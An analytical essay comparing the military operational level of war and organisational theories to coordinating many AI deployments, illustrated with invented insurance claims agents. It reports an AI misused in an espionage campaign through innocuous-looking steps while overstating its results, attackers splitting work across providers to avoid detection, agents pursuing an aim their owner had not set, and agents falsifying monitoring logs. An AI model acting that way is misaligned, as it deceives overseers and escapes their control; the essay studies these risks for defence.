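Armies faced a version of this coordination problem long before insurers did. They had to combine thousands of separate actions, far apart and under different officers, to produce one result. In response, military theorists named a level between the single battle and the whole war, where commanders plan campaigns, the *operational level of war*. The same three levels can be applied to AI, but the comparison holds only under certain conditions.

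### Why single battles stopped deciding wars

Classical military theory had two levels. The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz defined tactics as the use of armed forces in battle, and strategy as the use of battles for the purpose of the war. *Alien* (Kelly and Brennan, 2009), a history and critique of the operational level, argues that his era needed no level between them because kings and emperors still customarily went to war with their armies. They decided in the field whether to fight, for how long and what losses to accept, so the person who knew what the war was for also directed the fighting.

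Mass armies and industry broke this link. Field armies seldom exceeded 150,000 men in the eighteenth century, but Napoleon invaded Russia with 600,000 in 1812, and the Prussians invaded France with 1.2 million in 1870. In 1866, Prussia still defeated Austria in essentially one battle, at Königgrätz, with its king, chancellor and chief of staff at a single headquarters. Four years later, the German armies advanced on a 150 km front. They needed four linked clusters of battles to defeat France, the last at Paris, and the value of each victory now depended on what it made possible next.

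By 1895, the German general Colmar von der Goltz had described the new units. An *operation* is a group of marches and fights connected by a "common leading thought", perhaps with a pause for recovery before the next objective. A *campaign* is a group of related operations, for instance ones directed against the same hostile army.

The Soviet theorist Aleksandr Svechin named the planning of operations *operational art* in the 1920s. *Strategy and the Intervening Concept of Operational Art* (Milevski, 2015) quotes his definition, in which the planner starts from the goal of an operation and derives from it a series of tactical missions and the supplies they need. The course of the operation then depends on the material, time and forces available. Strategy combines operations to reach the goal of the war. *A New Look at Operational Art* (Buckel, 2021) quotes Svechin's image of tactics taking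 the steps that make up an operational leap and strategy pointing the way.

Another Soviet theorist, Georgii Isserson, warned commanders not to assume that tactical victories lead to success in the operation or the war. According to Edwards in *Does the Operational Level Exist?*, he urged them to think about the whole and feared that wars without operational art would break up into indecisive fights. Edwards also shows that poor tactical results can help the wider war, as at the Somme in 1916, where the Allies lost very many men for little ground but relieved the pressure on the French at Verdun.

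The US Army adopted an operational level of war in the 1982 edition of its field manual FM 100-5, while it was preparing to defend western Europe against successive waves of Soviet forces. The 1986 edition added the term "operational art", and similar definitions had spread to British, Canadian and Australian doctrine by the early 1990s. Kamena's *Operational Art Unbound* quotes the current American definition, from July 2025, which still describes operational art as a way of thinking that links tactical action to strategic objectives.

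### What a campaign planner does

A campaign planner decides what to do first, which forces and supplies each step gets, how quickly the steps follow one another, and when to stop.

Suppose an army has to reach a city 240 km away. It can advance 20 km a day, its lorries can supply it up to 120 km from the end of the railway, and engineers extend the railway by 5 km a day. After eight days, the army has advanced 160 km and the railway 40 km, so the lorries are at their limit. The army cannot reach the city before day 24, when the railway reaches 120 km, however quickly it wins its battles. Its planner could schedule a 12-day pause followed by a four-day advance. But a pause gives the enemy time to dig in, so finding more engineers might be better. If they doubled the speed of construction, the army could arrive on day 12 without stopping.

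This calculation does not depend on how well the soldiers fight, so a planner who knew only their test results would have overlooked the railway.

Modern forces make timing harder still. Kamena writes that ground manoeuvre takes days and air planning follows a daily cycle, while a cyber attack may take effect instantly but may also need months of preparation and work only once. He considers coordinating actions that move at such different speeds the central problem of operational art today.

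### Three levels for AI

*The Three Levels of Public Interest AI* (Sanders, 2024) applies the military terms to AI, using a health insurer as an example. At the tactical level, the insurer gives its customer service staff AI assistants to make them more productive and more satisfied with their jobs. At the operational level, it connects such uses, and the resources of the whole organisation, to a larger objective, such as moving to care centred on health outcomes.

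At the strategic level, which lies outside the company, Sanders wants people from several fields to agree on measurable public goals and write them into "term sheets" for AI. For public benefits, the goal might be to screen everyone who needs help in less than 20 minutes and decide their eligibility within 24 hours. He adds that AI could meet both time limits and still do harm by making the service cruder and less fair and making the staff's jobs more miserable.

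Sanders's operational level applies within one organisation. A wider version would treat each deployment as a tactical action, combinations of deployments across many organisations as operations, and a country's aims for AI as strategy. Sanders does not propose this wider version.

| Level | In war | Sanders's version | Reconstruction for the claims agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical | A battle | One targeted use of AI in a company | One deployment and its claims |
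| Operational | A campaign | The company's resources, tied to its objectives | Many insurers' deployments, with their shared suppliers and surveyors |
| Strategic | The purpose of the war | Measurable public goals for a whole field | A national aim, such as prompt and correct payment after storms |

Other work combines AI with military levels in ways that are easy to confuse with this comparison. The levels that Richard and colleagues use, from the model up to the deployed system, describe how much technology and organisation a tester examines, whatever its purpose. Hochfellner's *Operational Art In The Digital Age* (2026) discusses AI as an aid to military planning. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) describes software that would plan at the tactical and operational levels, but not the strategic level. Both concern AI as a planning tool, and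 using AI to help plan a campaign doesn't make a country's AI deployments a campaign.

### One director, many deployments

The comparison works well when one person directs all the deployments. Suppose 1,600 of an insurer's customers need their cars surveyed after a hailstorm, 300 of the cars no longer run, and the surveyors can do 100 a day. If the insurer's 20 deployments book the surveys in random order, customers wait until day 8.5 on average, whether or not their cars run. If the claims director has the deployments book the 300 broken-down cars first, their owners wait until day 2 on average and everyone else until day 10.

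The average wait over all 1,600 customers is still 8.5 days. The new order is better only because the director's aim is to get people back on the road, and some days of waiting matter more to that aim than others. A single agent could not have found this order, because it sees only its own claims.

The director would also have to plan pauses. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) considers how AI might affect 48 propositions about cyber conflict that other scholars had collected. One is that cyber conflict moves at network speed at the tactical level but more slowly at the operational and strategic levels. Another is that it has few operational pauses, if any. Richard and colleagues write that when agents delegate to one another, less time passes between a failure and its consequences.

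Soldiers have to eat and sleep, which gives their commander some time to notice a mistake. AI claims agents don't need breaks, so the director has to create that time, for instance by holding large payments for a day after every update.

### Harmless requests in one operation

An espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 fits the comparison even better, because it had an aim, people directing it and opponents. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* summarises Anthropic's findings. A group that Anthropic believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude against roughly 30 organisations. People set the objectives, and an automated system had Claude carry out most of the work in thousands of small steps. Each step looked like an ordinary security task, so the intrusion was visible only in the sequence.

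In von der Goltz's terms, the requests formed an operation because a common leading thought connected them, and that thought did not appear in any single request. A defender can therefore learn more from the sequence than from any one step. Suppose that one account in 10,000 belongs to such a group, and that each kind of step is twice as common among these accounts as among ordinary ones. After one such step, the chance that the account belongs to the group is only about 0.02%. Ten different steps, if they are independent evidence, multiply the odds by 2^10, or 1,024, and raise the chance to about 9%, which would justify a closer look.

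Irregular warns that attackers could divide their work among several AI companies' models. If an attack had ten steps and five companies each saw two, each company would estimate only about a 0.04% chance that the activity was part of an attack. The people directing the campaign would know the whole plan, but each company would see only its own two steps.

The campaign still depended on the people directing it. Claude regularly overstated what it had achieved, so they had to check its results, which slowed them down. Irregular has an interest in recommending more simulated attacks because it runs them with AI developers and other organisations, but its point about sequences doesn't depend on that recommendation.

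### No commander, no common aim, no opponent

The 10,000 claims agents have 500 owners and nobody in command, so no one can move surveyors from one insurer's customers to another's. Even a single owner isn't always in command. The agents in the Hugging Face incident all belonged to OpenAI but pursued an aim that OpenAI had not set.

The insurers also have no common aim. Even if a government declared prompt and correct payment after storms a national goal, each insurer would still want its own customers surveyed first. In a campaign, a commander can tell one unit to hold a difficult position so that another can advance, but no insurer would volunteer to have its customers surveyed last to improve results across the market.

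Finally, a military campaign has an opponent who looks for weak points and adapts. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* describes operational objectives as aimed at the "core" of the enemy's forces, such as an army group's command post. Insurers dealing with a hailstorm have no opponent and no such target. A joint effort by insurers against organised fraud would be much more like a campaign, because fraudsters respond to what insurers do. For most other problems, the military comparison could lead investigators to look for a plan behind a queue or cascade that nobody planned.

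Alliances are the best reply to this criticism, because they also bring together forces with different owners. Edwards notes that supporters of the operational level often stress its value in coalitions, where national borders and different command structures separate the overall intent from the fighting. Hochfellner likewise describes it as an interface with other state and non-state actors, as well as between strategy and tactics. Insurers could agree in advance to pool their surveyors after a storm and let one office assign them, which would give them a common aim and something close to a commander for a few weeks. However, they would have to negotiate that agreement first, because using the same AI model does not amount to one.

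### The dispute over the middle level

Military theorists disagree about whether an operational level exists. Kelly and Brennan accept Soviet operational art, which worked within a campaign that strategists had designed, but they object that the 1982 manual also gave the design of campaigns to the operational level. In their view, this reduced political leaders to "strategic sponsors" who set objectives, provide the means and wait for victory. They argue that it produced armies that were good at winning battles, but that those battles did not always help to win the war.

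They want political leaders to take back the design of campaigns, for two reasons. Only the national leadership can coordinate diplomacy, money and force. Aims and actions also have to influence each other constantly, because the fighting may show that an aim is impossible or not worth the losses, and someone with the authority to change the aim has to know that.

Owen went further in 2012 and denied that the operational level exists. Milevski quotes him as saying that tactics defeat armies, strategy wins wars, and the operational level is at best an odd way of expressing the need to be good at tactics. Milevski instead thinks operational art took over work that strategists had already stopped doing. After 1945, nuclear weapons turned their attention from using force to preventing war, and "strategy" increasingly came to mean national policy and the allocation of resources. That left officers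 to decide how to use forces in a campaign. Milevski would return that task to strategy, so that the people who allocate forces also consider how to use them.

Jackson (2014), in *Surrogate*, attributes the gap to the relationship between officers and politicians. Milevski quotes his argument that a broad idea of operational art lets officers discuss strategic questions that would otherwise seem beyond their remit.

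John Kiszely, who defends the operational level, argues that without it people easily come to see success in a war as the sum of tactical victories. He also argues that a campaign designed in one place and carried out in another is unlikely to succeed. Milevski replies to the first argument that Clausewitz made much the same point with only two levels. Clausewitz thought that capturing Paris in 1792 would almost certainly have ended the war, even if the French armies, which were weak at the time, had not been defeated. In 1814, capturing it would not have been enough if Napoleon had still had a sizeable army. Whether a local success decided the war therefore depended on the rest of the situation.

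Edwards takes a middle position, arguing that the level developed as a useful response to complex warfare but that whether an army needs it depends on the circumstances. Small Wars Journal's *It’s Just Tactics* proposes to abolish the level and keep the art. Its position is probably the most useful one for AI. Somebody has to connect the results of separate deployments to an aim, but that doesn't require a new layer of authority between insurers and the government.

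A separate layer could even cause the problem that worries Kelly and Brennan. Kamena extends their criticism to peacetime, when military planners who "campaign" against a rival for years may commit their country to a policy its elected leaders never chose. Something similar could happen with the claims agents if an industry committee were responsible for linking deployments to the national aim and measured average settlement time because that was easy. Insurers would concentrate on speed, and after a few years the country would have put fast payment ahead of correct payment without any debate in parliament.

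### Levels of planning and levels of outcome

American doctrine usually presents the levels of war as a ladder. Buckel's *A New Look at the Theories of Operational Art* (2021) objects that this suggests tactical actions affect strategy only through the operational level. A single bomber mission, or the conduct of one soldier, can have political consequences directly. One claims agent could too. If it refused a family's claim and the case reached the evening news, the government might restrict all such agents, even if the other 9,999 had made no mistake. A supervisor who looked only at patterns across many deployments would not foresee this.

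The Doctrine and Disorder blog post *Pick a Level. Any Level* makes a more fundamental criticism. It accepts the levels as a description of how smaller operations fit inside larger ones, but not as a description of results, because a war has only one outcome. On this view, an officer who says that his side won every tactical engagement and still lost the war is separating his own part from the defeat and blaming a level where he did not serve.

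People could use the levels of the AI comparison in the same way. The developer might report that its model passed every test, the insurers that their deployments met their targets, and the ministry that adoption rose as planned. All three reports could be accurate even if customers waited as long as before and received less than they were owed. Calling this success at all three levels would be misleading.

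The criticism goes a little too far. Even in a lost war, an investigator needs to know the results of the battles to find out what went wrong. Similarly, if the agents' error rates are low and customers still wait, she should look at the surveyors. Insurance also differs from war in that it has no single outcome, since policyholders, garages and insurers can fare quite differently. The levels are therefore useful for deciding who plans what, but to judge the results, someone has to decide whose results count.

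### Owning the link

The claims example has no commander or opponent, so much of campaign planning has no equivalent there. Isserson's warning still applies, because accurate agents at 500 insurers don't necessarily add up to prompt and correct payment. Somebody still needs to be responsible for connecting the agents' work to that aim. The insurance supervisor is the obvious candidate, although she can't command the surveyors or direct most of the agents. She would compare the insurers' records with the aim, find out what stands in the way, and take the problem to whoever can solve it.

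Sometimes that person is the one who set the aim. Suppose the minister promises that every damaged car will be surveyed within five days of a storm. In the earlier hailstorm example, with 20,000 damaged cars and 2,000 surveys a day, the last customer waits ten days, however good the agents are. The supervisor would have to tell the minister that keeping the promise requires either 4,000 surveys a day or permission to settle half the claims from photographs. The second option would be cheaper but would probably let through more wrong payments, and the minister would have to decide whether to accept that.

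## Comparisons with organisations

A chief executive has more authority than an insurance supervisor, but she doesn't see most of the work in her company either. Organisational theorists have long studied how separate pieces of work combine when nobody oversees all of them. Their ideas were about people, but some lead to predictions about AI deployments.

### Boundaries where interaction is weak

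*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) calls a system *nearly decomposable* if its parts interact strongly within each subsystem and weakly between subsystems. Its example is a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, temperatures even out within each room in hours and across the building in days. Each room behaves almost independently in the short run and depends on the other rooms only in aggregate in the long run. Once temperatures within each room have evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to follow the whole building.

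People in a company deal mostly with a few colleagues, so its departments can be treated as partly separate units. Simon identified social groups by who interacts with whom, rather than by who is near whom. For AI deployments, this suggests drawing a unit's boundary where interaction is weakest, which may not match the boundaries between companies.

Suppose the invented claims agents disagree about repair prices. If disagreement among agents at the same insurer halves each day, less than 1% of it remains after a week. If disagreement between insurers shrinks by only 1% a day, 93% remains after a week, and a supervisor could study each insurer separately for several weeks. But if agents at different insurers began to settle claims with one another and disagreement between insurers shrank by 20% a day, only 21% would remain after a week, and the supervisor could no longer study the insurers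 separately.

Simon also argued that stable subsystems make a large system easier to build. A watchmaker who assembles 1,000 parts in one go has to start again whenever he is interrupted, while one who first builds stable groups of ten loses only the group he is working on. If the chance of an interruption is 1% for each part, the first watchmaker takes thousands of times as long. By the same reasoning, an insurer should lose less work in an outage if its AI agents save each claim at several stages, so that an assessor can continue from the last one saved.

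Near-decomposability describes how the parts of a system interact, so an analysis based on it can leave out failures that have a shared cause. Perfectly insulated rooms would still overheat on the same day if they all had the same faulty thermostat. Simon considered the economy nearly decomposable except for consumption, because consumption has strong links to most other parts. An AI model that 500 insurers use needs a similar exception.

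The blog post *Simon on complexity* (2013) adds that non-linear causes are a problem for Simon's view. A weak link can have a large effect if the response to it is disproportionate, as in Granovetter's model, where one firm's threshold can determine whether all 99 other firms follow the first in delegating or none do.

### When an average describes the whole

*A multilevel approach to theory and research in organizations* (Kozlowski and Klein, 2000) distinguishes two ways in which a group acquires a property. In *composition*, the property is essentially the same in the group as in its members. If all the nurses on a ward take hygiene seriously, the ward has a strong hygiene culture, which researchers can measure by averaging the nurses' answers to a questionnaire. In *compilation*, members contribute different things, and the result depends on how these fit together. A surgical team's average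 skill, for example, does not show whether it has an anaesthetist. Kozlowski and Klein thought earlier research had focused too much on composition.

There are also intermediate forms, in which one member determines the result for everyone. For example, if the insurers' systems trust one another, an attacker only needs to break into the weakest one.

The claims agents' long-run error rate is a case of composition, and an investigator can estimate it from a random sample of deployments. The number of agents that fail on the worst day and how far a wrong price spreads are cases of compilation. To estimate these, she has to know which deployments share a supplier or exchange data.

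Even a simple average can mislead if the members differ. Suppose assessors across the industry change 10% of the agents' recommendations. Assessors at every insurer might change 10%, or those at half of the insurers might change 20% and the rest none. In the second case, 250 insurers may have stopped checking their agents, and the average would not show it.

### Normal accidents

In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, Perrow sorted technologies along two axes. The book grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. The first axis is *interactive complexity*, which is high when a system's parts can affect one another outside the planned sequence, in ways its operators cannot see or quickly understand. The second is *tight coupling*, which means that "there is no slack or buffer or give between two items" (Perrow, quoted in the essay *when accidents are normal*).

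In a system with both properties, several small failures will sometimes combine into an accident that nobody foresaw. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because the system makes them inevitable, even if they are rare.

The claims agents change position on both axes when they start settling claims with one another:

| | Agents handle only their own insurer's claims | Agents settle claims with one another |
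|---|---|---|
| Interactions | Mostly linear, from document to policy, estimate and payment | Complex, because one price can be an estimate, a demand and an entry in another insurer's records |
| Coupling | Loose, because a claim can wait for days and an assessor can take it over | Tight, because one payment can affect the next within an hour |
| Typical accident | An error that staff can trace within one company | Several small errors that combine across companies |

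For instance, one agent might record repair prices with tax and another without. A filter might treat any second message about a claim as a duplicate and delete it, even if it is a correction. Another program might raise an insurer's standard price whenever three recent invoices exceed it. Each fault is trivial, but together they could push up prices across the market and delete the corrections that would have stopped the rise.

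Tighter coupling between agents lets an error spread further before staff can stop it. Suppose each agent with a wrong price passes it on to an average of 1.2 others (a branching ratio of 1.2), and staff need a day to notice and stop it. When people settled claims between insurers by letter over ten days, staff caught the price before anyone else used it. If agents settle every hour, the price can pass through 24 rounds and reach about 470 agents on average, although most cascades die out early. If they settle once a day, it reaches only about two, so the insurers could prevent most of the damage by settling more slowly.

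Perrow gives air traffic control as a real example of such loosening. It was more tightly coupled until rules on the distance between aircraft and narrow, separate routes became technically feasible. He was more sceptical of additional safeguards. According to the publisher's summary of his book, he argues that they add complexity and may create new kinds of accident, and that tests of a new safety system helped cause the Chernobyl disaster. If all 500 insurers sent their payments through one new checking program, a fault in that program could stop every payment at once.

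He also saw a dilemma in managing such systems. Complex interactions require people on the spot who can improvise, but tight coupling requires everyone to follow central orders immediately, and no organisation can fully do both. An industry-wide off switch for the claims agents would work quickly, but whoever controlled it might know too little about individual insurers to use it well.

The theory is more useful for deciding where to look than for forecasting. Neither axis has an agreed unit, so two analysts could place the same system differently. In his review, *Charles Perrow’s Normal Accidents*, Collins notes that Perrow's 1999 afterword applied the theory to financial markets, which looks apt after the flash crash. But Collins finds the afterword's analysis of the year 2000 computer bug slightly overblown in hindsight. He also reads the book as evidence that better incentives and competent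 management could make many of these systems safer.

### The high-reliability reply

Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, asked why some organisations with dangerous technology have so few accidents. They studied American aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant. On a carrier's flight deck, aircraft take off and land about a minute apart, among fuel and weapons, and the crew is young and constantly changing. By Perrow's reasoning, these conditions should lead to frequent disasters.

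The researchers attributed the good record to several practices. Crews train all the time and report small mistakes without fear of punishment. Several people watch the same operation. When things get busy, whoever knows most about the problem makes the decisions, whatever their rank, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing.

Their findings suggest that, instead of slowing everything down, an insurer can run complex, tightly coupled agents safely if it pays for spare assessors, investigates near misses and lets any employee stop payments. However, the researchers chose organisations with good records, so they could not show how many others followed the same practices and failed. In 1993, Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of American nuclear weapons. He found a series of near-accidents that fitted Perrow's view better, even though the military had strong reasons to be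 careful.

The reply also assumes an organisation whose leaders put safety first. Each insurer could become such an organisation, but a market of 500 competing insurers has no leaders to set that priority.

### Experiments on the structure of AI teams

All four ideas come from research on people and machines without language models. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested how teams of AI agents perform under different structures. It covered 260 combinations of model, structure and type of task, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, such as financial analysis and software repair. Single agents and teams had the same tools, prompts and total computing budget.

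In an *independent* team, agents work alone and a program joins their answers without checking them. In a *decentralised* team, the agents debate. A *centralised* team has a coordinator that assigns work and checks it. A *hybrid* team also has a coordinator, but its agents can communicate directly with each other.

| Structure | Average success rate | Extra turns compared with a single agent | Trace-level error factor |
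|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | – | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 58% | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 263% | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 285% | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 515% | 5.1 |

The error factor in the last column estimates how much extra computation coordination failures cause. Independent teams had an error factor of 17, but they failed on only about 1.2 times as many tasks as single agents (63% compared with 53%). The error factor had no significant effect on success once Kim, Gu and colleagues controlled for the other measurements.

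The averages hide large differences between tasks. In financial analysis, a single agent succeeded 34.9% of the time and a centralised team 63.1%. In a planning task from the game Minecraft, a single agent succeeded 56.8% of the time and an independent team only 17.0%. Simon's idea fits this contrast well. One agent can read a company's filings while another follows the news about it, because neither job depends much on the other. But to craft an object in Minecraft, an agent looks up a recipe, moves the materials and presses a button. Teams split this short sequence into separate jobs, most of them unnecessary, and used their budget on messages about those jobs.

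Teams also tended to help less when a single agent was already good at the task, and the gains disappeared once a single agent succeeded about 45% of the time. This is the study's most robust statistical finding. If it still holds for later models, which can do more alone, teams will be useful for fewer of the same tasks. But the study included no models from after 2025, and in one of Anthropic's group-decision experiments, a newer model pooled information far better than older ones.

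Kim, Gu and colleagues also fitted a formula that picked the best structure for 87% of the combinations they had held back for testing. It was much worse at predicting the success rate on an unfamiliar kind of task, so the insurers could not use it to forecast their agents' success rate.

### How large a team should be

Kim, Gu and colleagues tested teams of up to nine agents. With one older Google model, performance peaked at seven. When total computation is fixed, each added agent leaves less for the others, and the number of turns grows faster than the team. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar optimum for building web applications, where teams of about eight used the fewest tokens per agent, but this does not measure the quality of the applications. Firms also become harder to run as they grow, and *Reliable agent engineering should integrate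 machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) proposes comparing what each extra agent adds with what it costs, as economists do for firms.

*Flag Game* (Pavlova and Tanaka, 2026), a study from NTT Research and Harvard, tested much larger groups on a task with a known answer. The agents must name the country of a hidden flag, chosen from 28, but each sees only a small piece of it. A red and white piece, for example, might come from several flags. In the main experiment, agents communicate in randomly chosen pairs, one pair at a time. One agent names a country and gives a reason, and the other stores the message in a memory that holds up to eight. All the agents ran on GPT-4o, and Pavlova and Tanaka aimed for 40 games at each group size, from four to 128 agents.

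Accuracy was highest with 16 agents. The kind of failure also changed with the size of the group. The ranges in the table come from varying how many agents had to agree for the group to count as having reached a consensus, and how large a rival camp had to be to count as a split:

| Agents | Correct consensus | Wrong consensus | Split between countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50–53% | 26–34% | 13–24% |
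| 16 | 50–53% | 0–11% | 18–45% |
| 128 | 38–41% | 0% | 57–60% |

To explain this, Pavlova and Tanaka divide the agents into three types. Some see a piece that clearly identifies the right country, some see a piece that points firmly to a wrong one, and the rest see an ambiguous piece and copy what they hear. If a is the share of possible pieces that are decisive, the chance that none of N agents receives one is (1 − a)^N.

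In one of the paper's examples, about 29% of pieces of evidence support the correct answer and 16% support a rival answer. In a group of four agents, the chance that nobody has evidence for the correct answer is 25%, so the group may agree on a wrong one. With 16 agents, that chance falls to 0.4%, but the chance that nobody has misleading evidence also falls, from 50% to 6%. Large groups therefore usually contain some agents convinced of the correct answer and others convinced of the rival, and neither side can convert the other.

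Large groups were also harder to correct. When the experimenters gave an informative piece to one agent in eight, accuracy rose by 40% in groups of eight and by about 17% in groups of 128. In a version where all the agents saw one another's answers, groups of eight that mixed GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 did better than groups that used only one of the models, apparently because the two models made different mistakes.

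Pavlova and Tanaka suggest that a split can be less dangerous than a wrong consensus, because a group that agrees on a false belief has nothing left to correct itself with. In the insurance example, somebody would at least notice if two insurers' agents disputed what a surveyor meant by "hail damage", but no dispute would arise if all the agents misread the phrase in the same way.

The researchers in both experiments designed the teams they studied, giving every agent the same goal and deciding who could talk to whom. The 10,000 claims agents, by contrast, have no common task and belong to 500 owners with competing interests. A claims director could use such results to organise her own 20 deployments, but a supervisor can't predict the whole market's behaviour from them. Pavlova and Tanaka warn against drawing conclusions about deployed swarms from their game.

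### Where agents are unlike employees

Organisations rely on differences between employees. If two assessors each miss 10% of wrong payments and their mistakes are independent, only 1% of wrong payments get past both. Two agents with the same average miss rate but an error correlation of 0.44, the figure for the most capable AI judges in the earlier comparison, would both miss about 5%. Two copies of one model have the same weights and might both miss even more. Correlated errors weaken one of the main high-reliability practices, having several people watch the same operation.

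An employee who approves false claims may lose her job or reputation or, in serious cases, go to prison. Sailors on a flight deck also have a personal interest in avoiding accidents, which could kill them. An agent has no career and no legal liability, so the threat of dismissal does not restrain it. The insurer remains liable, which gives it a reason to supervise the agent but no way to make the agent care about the outcome.

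Agents also work faster than supervisors can read. In the Hugging Face incident, they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. At one a minute, one investigator would need about 146 eight-hour days to read them. A manager can learn a lot by walking through an office or listening in a meeting, but she would need software to follow agents working at this speed, and the software might make mistakes.

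The essay *Engineering a Safer World* applies safety engineer Nancy Leveson's book of the same name to AI. It treats every supervising body, from a company's monitoring team to a regulator, as a controller that has to observe, understand, decide and act. Its main point about AI is that agents may interfere with any of these steps, for instance by falsifying the logs a company uses to observe them. Employees falsify records too, but automating research leaves fewer people who might notice and report it.

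The comparison with organisations, like the military comparison, is weakest across companies, because most of the deployments do not share an employer. Theories of organisation therefore apply better to one insurer's 20 deployments than to the population as a whole.

### Markets and ecosystems

When agents from different companies bargain or compete, they resemble a market more than an organisation. Each agent works for its own insurer, and prices coordinate them without a manager. Market theory explains why the first insurer to install a fast booking agent loses its advantage once the others install one too, and why agents that can see one another's offers may keep payouts low.

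In a market, a price can only inform a buyer, whereas a message from another AI agent may change the recipient's instructions. Simple market models tend to assume that buyers judge independently, but agents that run on the same AI model may all misjudge the same claim. These market models also include little about skills that disappear inside a firm, such as those of assessors who no longer practise.

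An ecosystem is a better comparison than an organisation when faults spread through similar agents or outsiders adapt to the agents. Garages that learn which invoices the agents approve are a little like insects that become resistant to a pesticide. The ecologists Robert May, Simon Levin and George Sugihara compared banks to ecosystems in 2008. They pointed out that dividing a system into compartments can stop damage from spreading, which is close to Herbert Simon's argument for thick walls between rooms.

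Ecology leaves out ownership, design and obligations. A developer may be able to send a correction to 10,000 agents overnight, and a court can order the developer to do so, whereas nobody can correct every wheat plant in a country that way. Insurers owe their customers correct payment, but an ecologist could call the population of claims agents stable even if it underpaid every customer.
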